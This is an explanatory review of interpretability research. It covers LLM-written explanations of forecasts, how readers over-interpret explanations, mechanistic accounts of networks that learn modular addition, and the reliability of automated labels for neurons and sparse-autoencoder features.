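An explanation can match the table it was written from and still not be useful. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann et al., 2026) tested this with forecasts of one household's weekly electricity use. The forecasting model used the previous seven weeks' consumption, the time of year and the number of public holidays. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote an explanation of each of 60 forecasts from the forecast's Shapley values. The same two models then acted as the readers and made 2,730 judgments across five experiments, with no human participants.

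| Task | Correct without the text | Correct with the text |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far off the forecast was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, in an experiment that also tried irrelevant texts | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast changes when three features change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five solved examples, with or without texts | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a forecast made from distorted data | 30.0% | 15.0% |

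Readers in all five experiments also saw the features and their Shapley values, so the comparison measures what the prose added to the numbers. The differences in the first four tasks are too small to distinguish from chance, but the experiments were also too small to rule out a modest benefit.

The drop in the last row is statistically significant. Lukassen and colleagues altered the records of previous weeks so that consumption looked low in winter and high in summer. The forecasting model processed these numbers as usual, and the Shapley values correctly divided its misguided forecasts among the inputs. The language models described those values in sensible prose. Their training data presumably included the fact that people use more heating in winter, but their descriptions didn't mention that the records looked strange. Readers who saw only the numbers noticed the problem in 30% of cases,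 and readers who also had the prose noticed it half as often. Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing a separate warning about unusual data before the explanation.

The paper also reports that the mere presence of text makes readers more confident, but the evidence is weaker than its summary suggests. In the experiment with irrelevant texts, average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 with no text, 3.95 with the right text and 3.90 with a text about a different week. Both increases are small, and the one for irrelevant text narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). In the first experiment, adding a text to the full set of numbers did not significantly raise confidence.

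The readers were language models, so the results apply most directly to systems in which one AI reads another's explanations. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 are much less capable than current models, which might be better at noticing strange data. Lukassen and colleagues think the effects could be larger in people, who tend to trust fluent writing, but they have not tested this.

### What people take from an easy explanation

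Studies with people have had mixed results. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts that explained a model's predictions, with and without a text written by a language model. With the text, participants rated their own understanding 0.35 points higher on a five-point scale and their trust 0.26 points higher. The increases were largest among people who had seen few such charts before. But the study did not test whether participants' understanding was correct, so the higher ratings could come from a helpful text or from a convincing but wrong one.

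In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people got 37.0% of answers right on a hard task alone and 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer. Adding an explanation did not improve their accuracy further, although their confidence had risen. However, an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found that explanations had no effect on confidence. About 200 participants' confidence ratings averaged 5.78 out of 7 without an explanation, and 5.78 or 5.70 with one of two kinds of explanation.

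Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, looked at what people believe after reading an explanation. They showed 200 people in Britain four explanations of a model that predicts the risk of disease. All four were accurate, because the models were simple enough to explain exactly:

- a chart of how the prediction changes as two features vary
- a bar chart of how much the model relies on each feature
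- a sentence giving the smallest change that would reverse the prediction
- the model itself, as an equation or a decision tree

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement but not the other. When it gave enough information, 85% of participants answered correctly for the chart with two features, 68% for the bar chart, 53% for the sentence and 50% for the full model.

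Participants did much worse on statements that couldn't be judged from the explanation. The bar chart, for example, shows how heavily a model relies on body mass index and insulin but not whether higher values raise or lower the risk. Most participants still answered "true" or "false" when asked whether raising both would raise the predicted risk. Of the four explanations, the sentence had the best result, with 39% correct, compared with the 33% expected from choosing among the three answers at random. With the bar chart and the full model, people who read too much into the explanation were also more confident than people who recognised its limits.

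Xuan and colleagues conclude that people over-read an explanation more easily when they find it easy. This holds for the two charts compared with the sentence, but participants found the full model hard and over-read it about as often as the charts, so ease can't be the whole cause. The study also doesn't show that prose is riskier than a chart, since people over-read the only sentence explanation least. It does show that an accurate explanation can leave most readers with a false belief about the model. A refusal letter that gives "length of credit history" as a reason leaves out the same information as the bar chart, and applicants will probably fill it in the same way.

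### Rebuilding a formula from its description

The texts so far describe a table, which describes a model. In *Evolving Explanations*, Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026) used models that are themselves short formulas, so they needed no table. They produced the formulas by symbolic regression, which searches for an equation that fits a set of data. One copy of Llama 3 8B, a small language model from 2024, described each formula in words. A second copy tried to reconstruct the formula from the description.

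This is a round-trip test, and it is stricter than He and Martens's check, which recovers only a few facts about a table. A program fed the same 200 random inputs to the original formula f and the rebuilt formula g, and took the largest difference between their outputs:

gap = max |g(x) − f(x)|

The description passed if the gap was no more than 2% of the output's standard deviation, which measures how widely the output varies. If it failed, the system asked for a more detailed description, up to the last of five levels. Across 250 runs, 84% eventually passed. Most of these needed only the second level:

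| Level | What the prompt asked for | Share of passing runs that ended here |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The overall trend | 4.8% |
| 1 | Each term and its direction | 63.3% |
| 2 | The relative size of the effects | 15.7% |
| 3 | Curves and interactions | 11.0% |
| 4 | A full account of every term | 5.2% |

A description of the overall trend was therefore enough in only about 10 of the 250 runs.

The results also varied between datasets. A formula's size here is the number of constants, variables and operations in it, so the invented lender's formula, 2 × income − 5 × card balance, has a size of seven.

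| Dataset | Size of formula | Passed | Median level needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes (real patients) | 9–13 | 80% | 1 |
| Friedman 1 (standard artificial test) | 12–17 | 62% | 2 |
| Friedman 2 (standard artificial test) | 3 | 100% | 1 |
| Artificial polynomial | 7 | 88% | 2 |
| Artificial trigonometric data | 5–17 | 90% | 1 |

#### What a passing description must contain

It seems odd that level 1 was so often enough, because the prompt at that level asked only for the terms and their directions. The loan model shows why these can't be enough by themselves. Suppose incomes are spread evenly between $20,000 and $100,000, and card balances between $0 and $20,000. The standard deviation of the score is then about 54 points, so a rebuilt formula may be wrong by at most 1.1 points for any applicant. A formula that gave income a weight of 2.02 instead of 2 would be wrong by 2 points for an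 applicant earning $100,000, and would fail.

"The score rises with income and falls with card debt" gives no hint of either weight. Level 2 would hardly help, because its prompt asked whether effects were strong, moderate or weak, and nobody can tell 2 from 2.02 by reading the word "strong". Unless a formula has no weights in it, a description that passes must almost certainly include the numbers. It is then the formula written out in words, whatever level of detail the prompt requested. Mayrhuber and colleagues print none of the passing descriptions, so readers can't check this directly, but the 2% tolerance leaves little room for anything else. (Some runs passed only after the second copy learned that its first attempt was wrong and by how much, so those didn't rely on the description alone.)

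Friedman 2 was an exception, with every run on that dataset passing. Its formula was always x₁ × x₂, which has no weights, so "multiply the first input by the second" conveys all of it.

A short description can therefore be complete when the formula is short. "Each $1,000 of income adds 2 points and each $1,000 of card debt takes off 5" would pass the test perfectly, and most applicants could use it to work out their own scores. A formula of size 17 might contain several weights and a sine, and a sentence that included them all would be harder to read than the equation. Mayrhuber and colleagues have not yet tested whether people find the passing descriptions useful, but list this as future work.

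A description can fail the test without being misleading. "The score rises with income and falls with card debt" and "at your income we would have refused you even with no card debt" are both true of the loan model. Nobody could rebuild the model from either sentence, but an applicant might learn more from the second than from the model's two weights. The test measures whether a description is complete, which matters most to a reader who wants to predict the model's output for any input.

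It may still be possible to put the formulas from the 16% of failed runs into words. When the system tried to explain the same formula several times, it often needed different levels of detail. In four of the five datasets, the level varied more between attempts at the same formula than between formulas. It was also correlated with the size of the formula, but only weakly (0.28). A stronger language model would probably fail less often.

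A description that passes is also accurate only about the formula, not necessarily about the data. On the trigonometric data, 90% of runs passed even though the fitted formulas explained only 12% to 30% of the variation. In Friedman 2, the true relationship involves four inputs and a square root, but the fitted formula leaves out two of those inputs and still predicts almost perfectly. A reader of its description would learn exactly how the model works but miss part of how the data arose.

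He and Martens could not have used this test on their paragraphs, even the ones without errors. Different models can give an applicant the same Shapley values, as the three rules for combining two warning signs did, so nobody could rebuild the model from a paragraph that reported those values perfectly.

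## A small neural network whose method fits in a few sentences

Mayrhuber and colleagues could rebuild formulas from text because the formulas were short. A counting argument shows that most possible models have no short description. A model with ten yes/no inputs and a yes/no output can receive 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of inputs. It can answer yes or no to each, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ different models. A vocabulary of 4,096 (2¹²) words allows 2⁴⁸⁰ texts of 40 words, including nonsense. Even if each text perfectly described a different model, only one model in 2⁵⁴⁴ would have a description that short.

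Allowing a text to be wrong for 10% of the inputs hardly helps, because it would still fit at most about 2⁴⁸⁰ models. All the texts together would then fit at most 2⁹⁶⁰ models, fewer than one in ten billion billion. With 86 words, there are enough texts for each model to have its own, but a typical model's text would be no more compact than a list of its 1,024 answers.

The argument is about models picked at random, and trained models are far from random. A random list of answers gives no clue to the answers missing from it, so a model that does well on cases it never saw in training must have picked up some regularity, which a description can use too. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) cites another reason for hope, which is that any function a computer can calculate efficiently breaks down into a manageable number of small steps,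 each depending on only a few variables. But "manageable" could still mean millions. Researchers have to look inside a particular trained model to find out whether it has a 40-word description.

### A short rule with no important features

Parity is the rule "answer yes if the number of ones is odd". This rule describes the model exactly, whether it has ten inputs or ten thousand.

A list of the model's top features would be useless, though. Changing any input reverses the answer, so no input matters more than another. If coin tosses set the inputs, someone who knows nine of the ten still has a 50% chance of guessing the answer. Shapley values measured against random inputs give all ten features equal shares, because the prediction moves away from 50% only when the last input is known, and each input comes last equally often. A lender with a model like this would have to pick its four "principal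 reasons" arbitrarily, and the applicant would wrongly assume the other six counted for less.

*On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2020) proposes a measure called effective complexity, the smallest number of top-ranked features that, when held fixed, keep the prediction roughly the same while the others vary. For parity with ten inputs it is ten, the highest possible value. This correctly indicates that no short list of features is enough to explain the prediction, but it doesn't rule out a short description of another kind.

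### Adding numbers on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found a different kind of description for a trained neural network. The network adds two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 if the sum is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Hours on a clock work the same way with 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

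The network is a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. It receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 51 comes after 50, and it scores each of the 113 possible answers. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it memorised those pairs and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed success that researchers call grokking.

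"It adds the two numbers modulo 113" is already a short description that predicts nearly every answer. But it would be equally true of a lookup table with 12,769 entries. Nanda and colleagues wanted to know how the network adds, and they concluded that it uses this method:

1. Place each number on a circle. The number a goes at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. The network represents the point by its coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa).
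2. Combine the two points into one at the angle w(a + b), using two identities from school trigonometry:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc). It reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer.
4. Do this for five frequencies and add up the scores.

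The method never has to subtract 113, because going all the way round the circle leads back to the same point.

On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 is 1. Each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300°, with coordinates (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90°, with coordinates (0, 1). The identities give a cosine of 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and a sine of −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which are the coordinates of 1 o'clock, at 30°. The answer 1 scores 1, its neighbours 12 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

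With 113 numbers on a circle, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998, so a small inaccuracy could make a neighbour score higher. But each frequency arranges the numbers in a different order, so an answer that is close on one circle is usually far from the right answer on another. The network in the main experiment used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6.

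### Evidence from inside the network

The weights that encode the input numbers make noticeable use of only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and later parts of the network use only five of those six. The weights that produce the final scores are sine and cosine waves at the same five frequencies, apart from a remainder of less than 0.55%.

The intermediate activations also fit this method. The network has 512 neurons, units that each add up weighted inputs and replace a negative total with zero. For 433 of them, a simple formula with a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variation in each neuron's output. When Nanda and colleagues combined the neurons' outputs the way the final weights do, cosines and sines of w(a + b) explained 93% to 98% of the variation in the results.

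They then intervened on the network and measured its loss, the error score that training tries to reduce:

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | Rises by 3% |
| Remove everything except the five frequencies from the final scores | Falls by 70% |
| Keep only the ten sine and cosine signals from the neurons | Falls by 50% |
| Remove those ten signals and keep everything else | Rises to a level worse than random guessing |

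Removing any one of the five frequencies also raised the loss significantly. The loss was already tiny, so the improvements made little practical difference, but they are good evidence that the description included everything the network needed.

Nanda and colleagues showed what the layer of neurons computes, but *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that they did not show how neurons that only add their inputs and set negative totals to zero manage to compute it. The later paper concludes that the layer approximates an integral, much as one can estimate the area under a curve by adding up thin strips.

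### Clocks and pizzas

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the method above "the clock" and argues that very similar networks use a different one. The clock has to multiply coordinates together in step 2. A transformer can do that with attention, the component that sets how much each symbol influences the next stage. Zhong and colleagues trained a network with its attention fixed at a constant value, and it still learned to add modulo 59.

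They concluded that this network averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07), which lies at 15°. Doubling that gives 30°, or 1 o'clock. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only needs to identify the line. These lines cut the circle into slices, which is why the method is called "pizza".

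The pizza method has a weakness that the clock lacks. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. So is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. The formulas for the scores differ accordingly:

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor shrinks every score when a and b are far apart on the circle. In the network with constant attention, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, while the clock formula explained only 75%. That network got 32.8% of pairs right with only one circle left and 91.4% with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually closer on another.

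Even the summary "it places the numbers on circles" was not true of every network. By Zhong and colleagues' strict measure, only 34% of their one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of their deeper ones arranged the numbers in circles. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, though earlier papers had reported only circles. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) still calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, which may be true of the networks researchers choose to write about.

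In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) revised the explanation again. They examined hundreds of networks, plus one that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the clock. In both the supposed clocks and the supposed pizzas, the neurons received the equivalent of the midpoint of the two numbers. They also proved that a pure clock cannot arise under certain conditions, which their trained networks almost always met. If they are right, "it adds the angles" is a wrong description of step 2 even for ordinary transformers like the one Nanda and colleagues studied. The rest of the 2023 description still holds, because both methods start with points on circles and end with scores that peak at the right answer.

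Many of the same researchers also looked for a description that covers every version. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) compare the networks' method to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder rules out most numbers, and only 10 fits both. A prime such as 113 can't be split into factors, but each frequency does something similar by favouring one group of answers, and the groups overlap at the right one. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the trained networks followed this pattern. The description fits both transformers and simpler networks with up to four layers because it doesn't specify how the two points are combined, so a reader couldn't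 learn from it that some pairs get lower scores than others.

A reader told only that the network "adds the numbers on a circle" couldn't predict which wrong answers score highest, but a more detailed account makes this possible. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed networks with two layers of weights, in which each neuron follows one frequency and contributes a noisy signal. In their idealised version, most of the noise cancels out, but some is left at twice each input. For 3 + 8 modulo 23, the right answer, 11, scores 10.5 (in arbitrary units), while 6 and 16 (twice 3 and twice 8) score 4.75 and all other answers score −1.

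The theory also implies that the only part of each neuron's cut-off function that matters is the part that treats positive and negative totals alike. He and his colleagues tested this by replacing the function in a trained network. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the square or the absolute value, which treat both signs alike, but dropped to about 4%, roughly chance, with the cube, which doesn't.

### Two explanations of how networks combine rearrangements

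Researchers also disagreed about a related task, in which a network receives two rearrangements of five objects and has to name the result of doing one after the other. The result is always one of the 120 possible rearrangements. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) explains that the test pairs contain only familiar rearrangements in new combinations, so a network can get them right only by learning the rule for combining them.

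*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) concluded that networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix (a grid of numbers) and multiply the matrices. Rotating a point on a circle is a special case, so the same explanation would cover modular addition. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studied the same problem and concluded that networks instead sort rearrangements into families, such as all those that move the first object to second place, and use the families to work out the result.

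Both teams had evidence from inside the networks for their short descriptions. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a pattern both teams had missed. The network learns a small set of vectors, for example five evenly spaced ones, and the matrices only swap these vectors around. This connects the matrices with the families, but it also gave researchers a third explanation and no obvious way to choose among the three.

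### Short proofs as a test of an explanation

Wu and colleagues chose using a test from Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. The idea is that someone who understands a network should be able to prove how accurate it is without trying every input. A good explanation leads to a short proof of a tight bound, meaning a guaranteed accuracy close to the real one. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it assesses accuracy and simplicity together.

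Gross and colleagues tried it on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their explanation fits in a sentence: the network pays more attention to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. Each step up in size multiplies the attention by about 3.4. They wrote 102 kinds of proof that used more or less of this explanation, including these:

| Method of proof | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
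|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Split the network into three paths and check each exhaustively | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of what the paths do | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer calculations than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third is sixteen times shorter than the second, but its guarantee is far below the real accuracy of 99.9%. Other proofs of about that length, which used less of the explanation, guaranteed an accuracy of only 35% or almost nothing.

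The guarantee weakens because a proof has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. Suppose the explained part of a network puts the right answer 5 points ahead, and an unexplained part can move any score up or down by 1 point. At worst, the right answer loses a point and a rival gains one, so the lead shrinks by 2 points and the network still gives the right answer. Three such parts could remove 6 points, and the proof would fail even if their effects nearly always cancelled out in practice. Fixing this requires explaining those parts or checking more cases individually, which makes the proof longer.

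For the networks that combine rearrangements, Wu and colleagues used their explanation to construct a proof three times faster than trying every input. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. They got no useful guarantee from either earlier explanation. This is a good reason to prefer their explanation, though someone might find a cleverer proof based on one of the earlier ones. When a network has no good guarantee, it is hard to tell whether the explanation is wrong or the proof is too crude.

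### Counting the corrections

Gauderis and colleagues measure explanations by description length, which is the length of the explanation plus any corrections needed to make it match the model. Suppose a model with ten binary inputs answers "yes if the number of ones is odd", except in three cases. Each word from the 4,096-word vocabulary takes 12 bits, so this eight-word rule takes 96. Each exception takes 10 bits to identify, which brings the total to 126 bits, compared with 1,024 for the full list of answers. A vague sentence may take few bits itself, but it needs many corrections, which add to the total.

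If a description only had to match the answers of Nanda and colleagues' network, the best one would be "it adds modulo 113", which needs almost no corrections and doesn't mention circles. Gauderis and colleagues therefore require a description to be detailed enough to rebuild each component it explains. They concede that the shortest description may not be the easiest for people to understand.

The length of a description also depends on the terms it uses. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks that multiply modulo a prime can be described briefly if each number is relabelled by its exponent as a power of a fixed number. Modulo 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. So 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, and adding the exponents gives their product, 3⁵, or 5. After this relabelling, the networks use only a few frequencies. Researchers had previously described them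 without it, and the networks seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition.

### Larger networks

Researchers have since found the same trigonometry in networks that do somewhat more. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports it in a model that looks up the values of variables and then adds them. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports it in an image generator that receives the numbers as pictures. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) extends the theory of why each neuron settles on one frequency to a wider class of operations.

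All of these are small models trained on exact arithmetic, where researchers know the right answer to every input and can guess what kind of mathematics to look for. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to describe a one-layer network trained on one task, and they expected that larger models would require automated methods. The proofs have also been limited to small models. Gross and colleagues' transformers had one layer and no neurons of the kind Nanda and colleagues analysed, and they could run every input as a comparison only when inputs had at most four numbers. Worst-case errors also build up from one component to the next, so an explanation of a deep network would have to leave out much less to guarantee anything useful.

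## Short labels for neurons and internal features

Language models have far more neurons than the 512 in Nanda and colleagues' network, so researchers usually have another language model label the neurons one at a time with a short phrase, such as "mentions of legal documents".

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, labelled all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. A neuron outputs one number for each token (a word or part of a word), and it "fires" on a token when that number is above zero. Most later work uses some version of their procedure:

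1. Run a large collection of texts through the model and pick out the ones on which the neuron fires most strongly.
2. Show these texts to a language model, in this case GPT-4, and ask for a phrase that describes what sets the neuron off.
3. Give only the phrase to a language model, have it guess how strongly the neuron fires on each token of some texts, and measure how well the guesses correlate with the real numbers.

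Perfect guesses would score 1. OpenAI, which published the work, reported that more than 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8 but that the vast majority scored poorly. A likely reason is that one neuron often fires on several unrelated kinds of text. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) describe this problem in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey of labelling methods.

Sparse autoencoders are meant to solve this problem. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large stock. Each direction in the stock is an internal feature. The first half of the network turns the activation into a list of strengths, one for each internal feature, and the second half multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results. The network is trained to keep nearly all the strengths at zero while bringing the sum close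 to the original activation. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that a typical sparse autoencoder has between 16,384 and 262,144 internal features, of which fewer than 1% fire on any one input. In the paper's examples, one internal feature fires on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", and another fires on misspellings such as "freind" and "recieve". Training doesn't name the features, so researchers label them much as they label neurons.

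Someone who reads the label "mentions of legal documents" will probably expect the feature to fire on every such mention and nothing else. They may also expect it to affect what the model writes about legal documents. A label can score well even if these expectations are wrong.

### Labels that depend on the collection of texts

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the meaning of neuron 221 in BERT, an early language model. Among questions from the website Quora, those with the highest values for this neuron asked about the meaning of songs. The highest-value sentences from Wikipedia reported dated events, such as an air battle on 15 September 1940, and those from novels described characters taking things out of briefcases, coats and pockets. Anyone who had used only one of these collections would have had a clear and convincing label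 for the neuron.

Other neurons also responded to different patterns in different collections of sentences, with an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across four collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested random directions, which mix the outputs of all the neurons arbitrarily. Two people read sets of the ten sentences that most strongly activated a neuron or direction. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of the sets for random directions. They agreed on a pattern in only 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences.

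Sentences with similar content have similar activations, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction in activation space tend to resemble one another. A shared theme among the texts that activate a neuron most strongly is therefore weak evidence that the neuron represents that theme. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every label on several collections of text.

### Precision and recall

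Suppose a neuron has the label "days of the week", and someone runs the model on 100 short texts:

| | Neuron fires | Neuron stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Text mentions a day | 6 | 4 |
| Text mentions no day | 6 | 84 |

The label fits 10 of the 100 texts, the neuron fires on 12, and 6 texts are in both groups. The label's precision, the share of texts fitting the label on which the neuron fires, is 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6. Its recall, the share of texts on which the neuron fires that fit the label, is 6 ÷ 12 = 0.5. For 90 of the 100 texts, the label correctly predicts whether the neuron fires, but a prediction that it never fires would be correct for 88.

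*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) measured precision and recall for 300 of the OpenAI labels that had scored at least 0.8. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

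These labels could score so well because the original test used only ten texts per neuron, the five on which it fired most strongly and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labeled "years 2000 and 2001". If one text in 1,000 mentions 2001, the chance that any of the five random texts does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The label would therefore almost always get a perfect score, even though it is wrong about 2001.

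Ambiguous wording also makes labels hard to evaluate. More than 30% of the OpenAI labels contain the phrase "related to", and Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food or only pizza ingredients. Two people could reasonably interpret this label differently and calculate different precisions for it.

### Internal features that stay silent

When an internal feature fails to fire on a text that fits its label, the label may be too broad, or the feature may fire on only some texts of the same kind for no obvious reason. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for the second problem without using labels. They showed a language model 15 texts on which a feature fires and had it write ten similar ones. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of new texts on which it fires.

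Researchers tested 2,061 of the roughly one million internal features in an autoencoder built for Google's small Gemma 2 2B model. Most did well, but among the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on a standard labelling test, 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer.

The new texts were good imitations. People compared 62 of those on which the internal feature did not fire with the originals and judged 79% of them indistinguishable, close to the 83% for texts on which it fired. But the sample leaves out rare internal features and those that stopped firing when the researchers shortened their texts. Together these made up about 79% of the internal features drawn from this autoencoder, so the results may not hold for them.

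Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in autoencoders with about 65,000 internal features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. One known cause is absorption, in which, for example, an internal feature for mathematics does not activate on algebra because a more specific one activates instead. Training favours absorption because it keeps the number of active internal features low. Someone who uses an internal feature labelled "harmful requests" to find harmful requests could therefore miss a whole category of them.

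### One label for 101 internal features

A label can also be accurate without identifying a particular internal feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 internal features of two small language models, using labels people had written by hand for an earlier project. The labellers used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared theirs with at least one other. They gave the label "plural nouns" to 101 features in 18 different places in the models. According to their notes, some of these features fired in algebra or scientific writing, while others predicted words such as "are" and "were".

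Picking out one of 722 items takes about 9.5 yes/no questions (2^9.5 ≈ 722). On average, a label gave as much information as 6.65 of those questions. The remaining 2.85 questions leave a reader who knows the label with the equivalent of about seven candidates.

McCann expects machine-written labels to be at least as repetitive, but did not test any. The figure of 82.1% would probably be lower in a broader sample, because the most common labels in this collection nearly all concern singular and plural forms.

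The label "plural nouns" may accurately describe all 101 internal features. It misleads only when someone writes that a model "uses the plural-noun feature", which implies there is only one. A researcher who removed a single feature to study how the model handles plurals could leave many others in place.

Ordinary scoring can't detect when a label fits two internal features equally well, because it tests each feature by itself. McCann suggests taking two features that often fire on the same texts and finding texts on which only one of them fires. A judge who sees only the first feature's label then has to say which of these texts that feature fires on. If the label fits both features equally well, the judge will be right about half the time. McCann has not yet tried this test on real labels.

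### High scores without reading the label

A language model can pass some tests of labels without reading the label. Neuronpedia, a public website that displays internal features and their labels, stores the results of a test called fuzzing. In this test, a language model reads a label and a short text with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. The correct answer is yes if the feature fires on the text and no if it does not.

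*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) reports that Neuronpedia cuts most of the texts on which an internal feature fires to 17 tokens, centered on the token where it fires most strongly. In tests of 500 internal features of GPT-2 small, answering yes whenever the ninth token was marked, without using the label, scored 0.979, where 0.5 is chance. Language models given the labels scored 0.838.

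Neuronpedia did not save the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them. If the marks on the silent texts were in random positions, the rule would score only 0.880, which is not clearly better than the language models. But a rule that only counts the marks, and so doesn't depend on their positions, scored 0.969.

OpenAI's 2023 data has a similar problem, because its files list first the five texts that activate each neuron most strongly. Guessing that the neuron fires throughout the first five texts and nowhere else scored 0.227 on 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's guesses based on the labels.

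This does not show that the language models used these clues. GPT-4 did not see the order of the texts in OpenAI's files. In the few Neuronpedia tests where the middle mark pointed to the wrong answer, the language models rarely followed it. Chen also compared 49 internal features with and without the clue and could not show that the clue changed their ranking. But a score of 0.838 is poor evidence for a label if a rule that ignores the label can score higher.

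Chen then cut new texts at random points, so that a token's position could not help predict where a feature would fire. A commercial model called Jev used the labels to predict where each internal feature would fire, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the real values. When Chen shuffled the labels among the features, the correlation dropped to 0.013, so the labels do contain real information. Jev had scored 0.478 on Neuronpedia's texts, but those were also shorter, which may explain some of the difference.

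A high score for a feature's label doesn't guarantee that the model has learned anything. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies, including one that compared trained language models with models whose weights were random. In several settings, feature labels for the two kinds of model got similar average scores.

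### What sets it off and what it does

So far the tests have covered only the texts on which a neuron or internal feature fires. Many readers will also take the label as a claim about how the neuron or feature affects the model's output, which may be quite different. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might make the model start the next word with a capital letter or help it count sentences. "Full stops" would accurately describe what sets the neuron off in either case.

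Huang and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's neuron labels identify neurons that affect a model's answers. They gave GPT-2 XL a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the output of selected neurons with their output for "The year after 2000 is". If these neurons carry the year, the model's answer should change from 2024 to 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Only neurons chosen by labels about numbers had more. Neurons chosen by directly measuring how closely they tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect, so the model did have neurons that affected its answers, but the labels did not identify them well.

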